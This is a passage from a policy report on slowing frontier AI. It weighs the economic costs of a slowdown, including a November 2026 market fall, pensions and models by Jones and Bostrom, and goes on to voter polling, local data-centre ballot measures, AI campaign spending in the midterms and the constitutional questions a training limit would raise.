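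People who want these rules can fairly reply that they never meant them to slow frontier AI. The writers went on strike over credit and pay. A parent whose child was harmed by a defective product deserves compensation whether or not the lawsuit delays the next model. On this view, legislators should ask whether a rule leaves workers and consumers better off after counting higher prices and lost access. Age checks for companion chatbots would probably pass that test, while a permanent ban on driverless cars probably would not.

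Rules on use could also make a later halt easier, which is an attraction for people whose main concern is extinction. Peter Barnett counts society's growing dependence on AI among the things that would make a halt harder. A country that still had human drivers, therapists and dockworkers would lose less if it had to switch its AI systems off.

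## What would a slowdown cost, and who would pay?

Even a country that depended little on AI would lose something by slowing it. Estimates often mix up four kinds of loss. Shareholders lose wealth when they expect less profit from AI. Builders, suppliers and their workers lose income as soon as investment falls. Patients and consumers wait longer for better medicine and cheaper goods. Somebody also has to pay for enforcement.

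Adding the four together would count some losses twice. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so if a slowdown delays a drug, the drug company's share price already reflects the lost sales. It doesn't reflect the drug's value to patients beyond what they would have paid for it.

### The market fall of 5 November 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress and several governorships, gave investors a chance to price a slowdown. At first they seemed pleased. *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.6% on 4 November to 7,688.62. But shares in some data-centre suppliers fell the same day. Vistra, a power company, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%.

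On 5 November the selling spread to most of the technology industry. The S&P 500 fell 4.36%, the Dow Jones Industrial Average 3.44% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite 5.52%, according to *How midterm stock market rout compares with previous crashes* (Stevenson, 2026). Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 9%, and its competitor AMD lost 17%. The next morning, South Korea's main index dropped so fast that the exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes.

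Investors mainly feared that states would stop companies from building data centres. *$2.5 Trillion Wiped Off the Nasdaq 100* (Sunny K S, 2026) gives Texas as the clearest case. Its Republican governor had already told the state's environmental agency to pause data-centre permits during a review, and the Democrat who will succeed him had campaigned on halting new projects until the state had safeguards. *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports an estimate by analysts at the bank UBS that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the capacity the United States expected to add in 2028. Some investors also expected Congress to regulate AI more strictly.

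Reported losses range from $2 trillion to $3 trillion because journalists counted different companies at different times. Gioino reports a loss of over $2 trillion in the first hour of trading and roughly $3 trillion across all US shares by the afternoon. The Straits Times reports a loss of $2.5 trillion at the close for the Nasdaq 100, which covers only the largest companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Stevenson reports a loss of nearly $3 trillion for the S&P 500. Many companies belong to both indices, so the figures overlap.

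The S&P 500 had climbed back to 7,549.94 by 9 November, according to Associated Press' *US stocks rally and recover most of last week's losses* (2026). Ten days later it had fallen to 7,175.83 after six straight losses, which ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) attributes to worries that the AI boom might be over. It closed at 7,297.07 on 4 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That is about 5% below its level before the first fall, but nearly 7% higher than at the start of the year.

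### Why the fall is weak evidence of social cost

Share prices reflect only expected profit, so a fall in them can overstate the loss to society. If a court made developers pay authors for training data, AI shares would fall, but much of the money would go to authors, so society would lose far less than shareholders. A fall can also understate the loss because it leaves out what patients and other consumers lose. Investors also gain little by pricing in human extinction, because they would not survive to profit from it.

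Investors also feared limits on data centres more than limits on frontier training. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each fell only 2.2% on 5 November, about half as much as the S&P 500. Both companies already own many data centres, which might become more valuable if new ones were limited. CoreWeave and Nebius, smaller firms that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent out the chips, fell 10% and 15%. A limit on training could have hurt quite different companies.

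Not all of the market's losses since the election can be blamed on regulation. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since 6 October, mostly before voting began, as borrowing became more expensive and investors doubted that AI spending would pay off. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI wipeout erases post-election rally* (2026) adds that Qualcomm, a chip company, had just reported weak sales of smartphone chips. Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributes November's losses both to fear of tougher AI regulation and to expectations of high interest rates. By 4 December the main worry was whether AI could earn enough to justify the investment, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

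Shareholders could lose more than the $3 trillion fall, because the market reacted only to a change in the odds of a slowdown. If the election raised the chance of a severe building freeze by 20 percentage points, and that fear explained the whole fall, the freeze itself would cost shareholders about $15 trillion. Nobody knows how much the election changed the odds or how much of the fall that fear explains, so the fall is not a reliable estimate of what any particular law would cost.

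### Investment, jobs and pensions

American spending on data centres this year equals a little over 2% of the country's roughly $32 trillion economy. AI's share of growth is larger than its share of output, because growth measures the change from one year to the next. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but 92% of its growth. That category includes plenty of software unrelated to AI, and he didn't subtract imports. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis counted a narrower group of AI-related investments and attributed about 39% of growth to them over the first three quarters of 2025. NPR's *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* (2026) reports annualised growth of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026 and calls AI a big driver of the economy.

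If a slowdown halved data-centre spending, and half of that spending goes on imported equipment such as chips made in Taiwan, American output would fall directly by about $190 billion, or 0.6%. Households would also spend less as their shares lost value. A common rule of thumb is that they cut spending by about three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose, so a lasting $3 trillion fall in share values would cut spending by another $90 billion, or 0.3% of output. Together these losses would hurt, but wouldn't by themselves cause a deep recession. A wave of defaults among heavily indebted data-centre companies could make the downturn much worse.

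Some of the loss would be temporary, because building fewer data centres would free some electricians, power and credit for housing and factories. Inflation is high, unemployment is 4%, and investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates next week. But the shift would take time, and the November jobs report was weak. Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added, and an ING economist quoted by Xinhua saw real encouragement only in construction and manufacturing, both of which a building freeze would hurt.

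Pension savers are exposed to a fall in AI shares through ordinary index funds. Americans had about $48 trillion in retirement accounts and pension funds in September 2025, according to the Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers. If half of that is in American shares, and about 40% of the market depends on expectations about AI, as Axios reported, then nearly $10 trillion of retirement savings does too. A worker with $100,000 saved and 60% of it in an S&P 500 fund lost about $2,600 on 5 November. If the AI-dependent part of the market halved in value, she would lose about $12,000. She could wait for a recovery if she were 35, but might not be able to at 64. Rich people would still bear most of the dollar losses, because the wealthiest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares.

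### Later benefits and the price of enforcement

If AI would add half a percentage point a year to growth, a one-year delay would leave output in each later year about 0.5% lower than without the delay. In today's U.S. economy, that is $160 billion a year, or around $470 per person. The half point is an assumption. Some economists expect much less, and people who expect AI to automate research expect far more. Medical delays would also lead to deaths, which are harder to put in dollars.

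Enforcement would cost the government comparatively little. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, spends a little under $1 billion a year. An AI agency of the same size would cost about 0.13% of what companies are spending on data centres. The more serious harms would be lost privacy, less freedom of research, and safe products delayed by mistake by a cautious regulator. Courts might also order the government to compensate owners.

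### Jones: how much is a lower risk worth?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, compares such costs with the value people place on staying alive. It uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from choices such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, they would pay a total of $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of output each year.

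Jones compares the risk from AI with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. He also builds a model in which spending on safety reduces AI risk, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. In most of the cases he considers, people should spend at least 1% of output a year on reducing AI risk, even if they care nothing about future generations.

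By this standard, the money costs of a slowdown look small. Even if the whole $3 trillion market fall were a true loss to society, it would come to about $8,800 per American. Jones's figure implies that people would pay that much to remove a risk of less than 0.1%. Losing $470 a year for 20 years comes to nearly the same amount.

Using Jones's figure this way has two problems. First, economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, and the estimate stops making sense for large ones, because few people could pay $1 million to avoid a 10% chance of death. Second, Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, which is a different policy from delaying it. A delay may hold back medicine that would have saved lives, and those lives must also be counted at $10 million each.

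In his earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. How long people should run AI then depends heavily on how quickly their pleasure in extra money fades. If it fades slowly, they should let AI run for about 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it fades somewhat faster, they should stop after four or five years, because they are already comfortable and have more to lose. But if AI also extends lives, even people who care little about extra money will accept much larger risks.

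### Bostrom: the people who die waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the danger of advanced AI widely known with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts only the interests of people alive today, all of whom will die without some great advance in medicine. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal.

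In his simplest calculation, people have an average of about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence ended ageing and disease, so that everyone kept the low death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Forty is about 3% of 1,400, so even if building superintelligence had a 97% chance of killing everyone, average life expectancy would not fall.

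That calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it, and it gives the 1,000th year of life the same value as the next one. Bostrom's fuller models let safety improve during a delay, give less weight to distant years, and allow for diminishing value in very long lives. In many versions, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, for instance by causing a recession or prolonging other dangers that advanced AI might have reduced. Critics reply that economies prospered long before advanced AI, and that a more powerful system might just as easily add to those dangers.

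### A break-even rule for delay

A simplified version of Bostrom's comparison shows how much safer a delay has to make AI to be worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that AI kills everyone if developers don't wait. Let *D* be the share of people who would die during the delay but whom AI would have saved, and *R* the amount by which the delay reduces *p*.

Without the delay, a share (1 − *p*) of the people now alive survive to benefit. With it, the share is (1 − *D*)(1 − *p* + *R*). The delay saves more people than it costs when:

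*R* > *D*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *D*)

About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. On Bostrom's hopeful assumption that AI would have prevented every death, *D* is 1.5% for a two-year delay. If the risk of extinction is 20%, the delay must cut it by at least 1.2 percentage points, to 18.8%, to save as many lives as it loses. If it cut the risk to 17%, about 144 million more of the people now alive could expect to survive. If it cut the risk only to 19%, fewer could expect to survive than without the delay.

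Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way.

| Assumption for a two-year delay | Risk reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The example above | 1.2 |
| The starting risk is 5%, not 20% | 1.4 |
| AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths | 0.12 |
| The delay has a 5% chance of never ending | 5.5 |
| Future people count equally, and there would be as many of them as are alive now | 0.6 |
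| Future people count equally, and there would be 100 times as many | 0.012 |

The medical assumption probably overstates AI's benefits. Even a superintelligence would need time to test drugs and get them to poor countries, and some people would still die in accidents and wars. Many people who die are also old, and if AI only let them complete an ordinary lifespan, each might gain 15 years, whereas the average person would lose 40 years to extinction. Adjusting for this lowers the break-even point in the first row to a little under half a point.

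The possibility of a permanent pause is the best argument against delay in the table. But the 5.5-point figure assumes that living without superintelligence is no better than dying, which is roughly true only if you compare 40 more years with 1,400. Someone content with an ordinary life would worry much less about a permanent pause.

Counting future generations changes the case for delay the most. A short delay would harm them little, while extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), where he calculated that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone who might ever live, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. His newer paper is consistent with this because it deliberately leaves those people out. Its answer is therefore incomplete for a reader who cares at all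 about people not yet born.

Nobody has measured *R*, so the rule's result depends on a guess. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, a well-timed delay easily passes. If researchers learn little during the delay, or less careful developers use the time to catch up, *R* could be zero or negative, and the delay would then fail however much weight we gave to future generations.

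The rule also hides a conflict between age groups. An 80-year-old with heart disease could lose her only chance of a cure during a two-year delay. Her grandson would probably live through the delay and has more years to lose if AI goes wrong, so the two could agree on the risks and still want opposite policies.

### A training limit or a building freeze

Who would pay depends on the kind of slowdown. The table compares a national halt to new data centres with a limit on training that leaves existing models running.

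| Cost | Training limit, with existing models running | Halt to data-centre building |
|---|---|---|
| Share value | Falls mostly on owners of frontier developers and chipmakers | Falls mostly on owners of chipmakers, power suppliers and indebted data-centre builders; owners of existing centres may gain |
| Investment and jobs | Builders and suppliers lose later orders if companies need fewer chips; some AI researchers lose work | Construction workers and suppliers lose work at once; local governments lose expected tax revenue |
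| Delayed benefits | Users keep current tools but wait for better ones; patients wait for whatever only better models could discover | Users pay more or accept tighter limits as demand outgrows the supply of chips; patients wait too if research slows |
| Enforcement | Governments and developers pay for inspections that can tell training from inference | Permit offices do most of the work, at little extra cost |

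Pension savers would lose under either policy. The electrician would do much better under a training limit, because companies would still need buildings to run existing models for more customers. People who live near a proposed data centre might prefer the freeze, which could spare them noise and higher power bills.

A freeze would also provide less safety for the money, at least at first, because users would pay more while frontier training continued, as Masley described. A national freeze lasting years would eventually limit training too, but construction workers would lose income from the first day.

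## Would voters accept the costs?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but pollsters have rarely asked them what they would give up to slow it down. When pollsters do mention a downside, it usually affects the country as a whole, such as losing the lead to China. Respondents can accept that without expecting higher bills or lower pay.

### Polls that name no price

The polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, by 76% to 54%. Hendrix compared this poll with four other national polls from 2026. Across the five, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

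CBS News and Quinnipiac University produced the two ends of that range about a week apart, so wording probably explains much of the difference. CBS asked what companies should do about "the speed of A.I. research and development", and 12% said stop while 43% said slow down. Quinnipiac asked whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30% said stop while 47% said slow down. Quinnipiac's phrase gives a reason for the halt and implies that it will end. In the CBS poll, only 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, so proposing a pause may be riskier for a politician than it would seem from the Quinnipiac poll alone.

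### Slower progress, or a lost lead

Four polls attach some kind of price to their question.

| Pollster | When, and who answered | The choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025; US adults | Keep safety and data-security rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% to 9% for keeping the rules |
| Fox News | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for care |
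| Change Research | 3–7 April 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, "even if it means potentially ceding the lead in AI to China", or no stricter rules | A majority for stricter rules |
| Politico | Early 2026 | A new data centre nearby, first with no stated cost and then with higher energy bills | 37% support at no stated cost, 23% at $5 a month, 12% at $50 |

Gallup's overwhelming result may partly reflect the wording of its question, which asked about keeping rules. People tend to favour keeping what they think they already have. The United States had few federal rules on AI safety to keep, and *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* notes that the poll did not explore which rules people meant. A respondent could have been thinking of anything from password standards to a limit on training. The same survey found that 79% thought it important for the United States to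 have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people evidently want both safety rules and a lead in AI.

The Fox News question is easier still to answer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes it as a choice between a careful approach and a rapid one, and few people will tell an interviewer that they oppose being careful. The question mentioned China only as a reason for speed, so voters had to infer that caution might mean falling behind.

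Change Research's poll is the best test of the China argument because it told voters outright that China might take the lead. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* reports a majority for stricter rules but doesn't give its size. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even after hearing about China. The firm's earlier poll, in March 2025, asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter rules that made American companies less competitive globally, and found majorities in favour across party lines. Republican support may have weakened since then, but the different wording of the two questions could also explain the change.

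Losing the lead in AI would also bother voters less than it might seem, because many Americans don't think the United States has it. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 for *What Americans think about the global AI race*, and 36% said China was more advanced in AI, while 12% said the United States was. American companies are actually several months ahead. Only 43% called American leadership extremely or very important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say this, by 54% to 34%, which may partly explain why Republicans are less keen on strict rules.

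### Five dollars a month

In a Politico poll, even a small increase in energy bills reduced support for new data centres. Draeger (2026), in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell by 14 points, to 23%, if the data centre added $5 a month to their energy bills, and by another 11 points, to 12%, if it added $50.

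This result shows that few people will pay much for AI infrastructure, which supporters of a slowdown might welcome. It doesn't directly measure what people would pay to slow AI, but it should worry anyone planning to ask them to pay. AP-NORC found that 64% of adults thought AI was moving too fast. If support for a slowdown started there and fell at the same rate, about 40% of adults would still support it at $5 a month, and 21% at $50. The decline could be much gentler, because people may value protection from dangerous AI more than a nearby data centre, but nobody has measured it.

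By a rough estimate, the growth lost to a one-year delay would cost each person about $470 a year, or $39 a month, which is much closer to the higher of Politico's two prices. But nobody would be billed for it. People would earn a little less than they might have, and most would never know. Such a slowdown could stay popular for years while costing more than a visible $5 charge that voters would reject.

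Many voters may not believe that a slowdown would cost them anything. In an Economist/YouGov poll that Draeger also reports, 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country and only 7% expected it to increase them. To most of those who expect job losses, slowing AI sounds like a way to keep their jobs. If a pollster told them it would mean fewer jobs, some would reject the premise instead of weighing the trade-off.

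None of these polls mentions that people might lose income, a job or part of their savings if AI is slowed. No national poll with a representative sample appears to have asked whether people would accept such losses. Newsweek's *Would you accept a weaker economy to keep AI in check?* (2026) came closest. It asked readers, on the morning after the post-election fall in share prices, whether controlling the technology boom should take precedence over economic growth. Readers chose whether to vote, so even a lopsided result would be weak evidence of national opinion.

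### An experiment in seven countries

Ordinary polls usually vary one thing at a time, and people can often guess which answer sounds responsible. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between packages with randomly varied features. The random variation lets researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice.

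They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposed regulations, three each for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Every proposal had three features:

- **Purpose:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"
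- **Who would develop it:** government authorities or technology firms
- **Where it would apply:** at the national or the international level

People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government authorities and international rules, but each by only about three points. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, which narrowed the gap between safety and innovation. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time, by a rough calculation.

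That is a clear preference, but much weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%. Unlike Gallup's question, this one let respondents choose innovation without supporting cuts to safety rules, and it had no "unsure" option. Most respondents also lived outside the United States. Americans, along with the British and the Germans, had among the strongest preferences for safety, while in China the preference was too small to rule out chance.

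Left-right ideology made no difference to what people wanted from regulation, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to build a cross-party coalition. But well-paid, highly educated people in managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Legislators and their advisers mostly belong to that group, so they may underestimate how much their voters care about safety.

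The experiment can't show whether people would accept the costs of a slowdown, because no proposal would have raised their bills or lowered their pay. Respondents who chose safety gave up only a rule that promoted innovation. The proposals also concerned uses of AI, and none would have limited the training of frontier models. Lundgren and Tallberg acknowledge that they reduced regulation to three features with two options each and measured opinion only once. They did so before the break-ins of summer 2026. They also found that even the less popular features were rated above the midpoint of the scale, so many respondents seem to like almost any regulation of AI. Researchers could estimate what people are willing to pay by adding a monthly household cost as a fourth feature, set at random to $0, $10 or $40.

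### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and favoured restriction in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) sorts the results by type.

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban, such as one on large data centres only | 12 |
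| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a public vote on large projects, or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved an advisory statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected an advisory statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards a project | 6 |
| Rejected a proposed review requirement | 1 |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected the review requirement. Ohio held 21 of the votes, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five banned all data centres. All three moratoriums were in Maine.

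These results are stronger evidence than a poll because all but nine of the 40 votes had legal force. Voters also turned down the construction work, investment and property tax that a data centre can bring. A town that bans one may have to raise its other taxes or do without the money.

But most voters were probably refusing a local burden and had no reason to think they were giving something up to slow AI. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) attributes the results to worries about electricity costs, land use and local control. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) adds anger about pollution. Residents of a town with a ban avoid the noise and can still use ChatGPT, because it can run in a data centre in another county. Few of them would have worked on the site, and those few were easily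 outvoted.

A national slowdown would not offer voters the same bargain, because nobody could leave the cost to the next county. The towns that voted are also not representative of the country, since a measure tends to reach the ballot where a developer has proposed a project and the neighbours have organised against it.

Some of the measures suggest that voters would accept data centres on better terms. Developers of very large data centres in Perry, Ohio, must now give the community financial guarantees to get certain tax breaks. Grove City, also in Ohio, will require a public vote on any development that covers over 50 acres or needs more than 20 megawatts of power or 500,000 gallons of water a day. A company that paid for its own power supply might win such a vote, and AI development would then continue at a slightly higher cost.

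Broader freezes also have support. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University that Trapnell cites, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data-centre construction. More work would be lost under a statewide ban than under a town's, and Ohio has more than 200 operating data centres, so many residents must know someone who works on them. But the result, as reported, doesn't show how many respondents would change their minds if they heard about the lost work.

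### Why a majority may not get its law

Local voters can ban a data centre directly, but the United States has no national referendum. A limit on training would have to pass Congress, whose members respond to the issues that decide votes. The evidence conflicts on whether AI is one of those issues. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI ranked last among 13 issues that people said they cared about.

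Both findings can be true. A voter may name many major factors, and the exit poll combined AI with data centres, which people associate with their electricity bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that more voters named other factors, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The September poll deserves some extra weight because the group that commissioned it would have had good reason to publicise a higher ranking for AI. Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns on AI safety, had just founded that group.

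Candidates thought that promising to hold technology companies to account would win votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements on this theme, which cost about $60 million. It found only two Democratic advertisements that mentioned the big technology companies between 2020 and 2024. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep criticising these companies, so its count may be generous. Even so, the most common theme in the advertisements was the cost of living or corruption in Washington. Some candidates called for pauses on data centres or warned of AI's dangers. But a new member of Congress who won by campaigning against high electricity prices has no mandate to limit AI training, and could keep her promise by making data centres pay for their own power.

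Voters also disagree about who should act. In the Fox News poll, 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI better, while 23% preferred the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. A party that passed a bill to slow AI could therefore expect little credit, and a lot of blame if the economy weakened. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

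AI companies have far more reason to focus on AI limits than any voter does. If a training limit would cost a developer $10 billion, spending $100 million to stop it is a good investment if the campaign has more than a 1% chance of working. The benefits of the limit would be spread over everyone, so no single voter would gain enough to spend a weekend fighting for it. Economists use this logic to explain why governments keep farm subsidies and import tariffs that cost most people money.

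Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. US companies spend about that much on data centres in two hours. Some of the money went to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. Much of the rest went to super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The report adds that companies keep lobbying after the winners take office, when the details of a law are still undecided and few voters are watching.

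### What the campaign money bought

The AI industry funded opposing sides. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Anthropic gave to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

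Groups that favour AI regulation outspent pro-industry groups. Gage, using campaign finance records up to 6 November, puts AI super PAC spending at $72.3 million. Public First and other pro-regulation groups spent $44.4 million, and pro-industry groups, chiefly Leading the Future, spent $27.9 million. These figures cover only independent spending on federal candidates, so they leave out staff, state races and general issue advertising. The writer Molly White, who runs a separate tracker, puts total AI spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million.

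Nearly a third of the money went to one House primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) calls it the most expensive House primary of the year. That article and *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) cover the results of the main contests.

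| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future against Alex Bores, $8.1 million; Public First for him, $15 million | Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
| South Carolina Senate | Groups linked to Leading the Future for Darline Graham (Republican), $4.8 million | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future for Aaron Flint (Republican), $590,000 | Flint lost |
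| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary, $509,000; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, against her in November, $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th | Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican), $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), $260,000; Public First for Scott Singer (Republican), $857,000 | Moskowitz won |
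| Nebraska Senate | Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican), $274,000 | Ricketts won |

Leading the Future defeated Bores, but another supporter of AI safety won instead. After that, it largely avoided close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

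For that reason, an overall win rate means very little. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how easily a super PAC can inflate one. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI donors copied, claimed to have backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Groups that attacked AI companies did better. Guardrails Alliance and a similar group, Tomorrow Together, together opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But Democrats had an exceptionally good year, and many of the losing candidates backed by AI money were Republicans in close races. If most of the 11 were also Republicans, as Buckhout was, many of them might have lost anyway. Public First's defeat in Florida also suggests that the Democrats' strong year mattered, since the Republican it funded there lost even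 though the group supports stronger safeguards.

The results weaken the threat that the industry will punish a member of Congress who limits AI, though they don't prove that voters will reward one. A super PAC's power depends mostly on fear, because it can afford to attack only a few people. Leading the Future spent $8.1 million against a state legislator as a warning to others. In South Carolina, the group's support became a liability for the candidate Annie Andrews nicknamed "Data Center Darline", and Andrews won.

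## Would courts uphold the restrictions?

If Congress passed a pause, developers could go to federal court the same day and ask a judge to suspend it. No American court has ruled on a limit on AI training, so lawyers must argue from cases about encryption software, hydrogen bombs, raisins and gold mines. The outcome would probably differ for a training limit, which forbids runs above a compute threshold; a research limit, which stops people from pursuing or publishing certain methods; and an order to idle chips that a company already owns.

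### Is a training run speech?

A judge hearing a free-speech claim asks whether the law restricts speech and, if so, whether it targets the content of that speech. A law that targets content must pass strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule, and the government usually loses. A law that burdens speech only as a side effect faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest, and the government usually wins.

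In the best-known software case, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, that he needed an export licence to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals panel held that source code expressed his ideas to other programmers and that the licensing rule unlawfully restrained speech in advance. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision does not bind other courts. Later courts have mostly agreed that code can be expressive, but have still let governments regulate what it does.

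*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which nobody reads to learn another person's ideas. Scher also helped write MIRI's draft treaty. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), Mark presents the analysis as a starting point. But according to Lawfare, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla led a comment warning that export controls on publishing weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

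That dispute matters most for a ban on publishing weights. A training limit applies before the weights exist, so developers would need a different argument. They could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on newspapers' ink and paper, and argue that a chatbot needs computing power as a newspaper needs ink. But a limit of 10^25 operations applies whether a model writes poems or designs proteins, and whatever opinions it might express, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

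In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld, under that standard, a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices deferred to Congress's judgement on national security, although some 170 million Americans used the app. The Court would probably also accept a training limit meant to prevent a catastrophe, provided Congress had gathered evidence for it, since it accepted so much disruption to prevent data collection. An order to idle chips has even less to do with speech, unless officials choose a company because of its opinions.

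Rules on release are riskier. Mark and Scher note that if courts treat releasing a model as speech, a licensing scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government must justify each refusal. Under the MONITOR Act, a short-staffed agency could lose a lawsuit because it decided too slowly. Safety tests for particular outputs, such as instructions for a biological weapon, might also have to pass strict scrutiny. They could survive it, since in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful dispute resolution.

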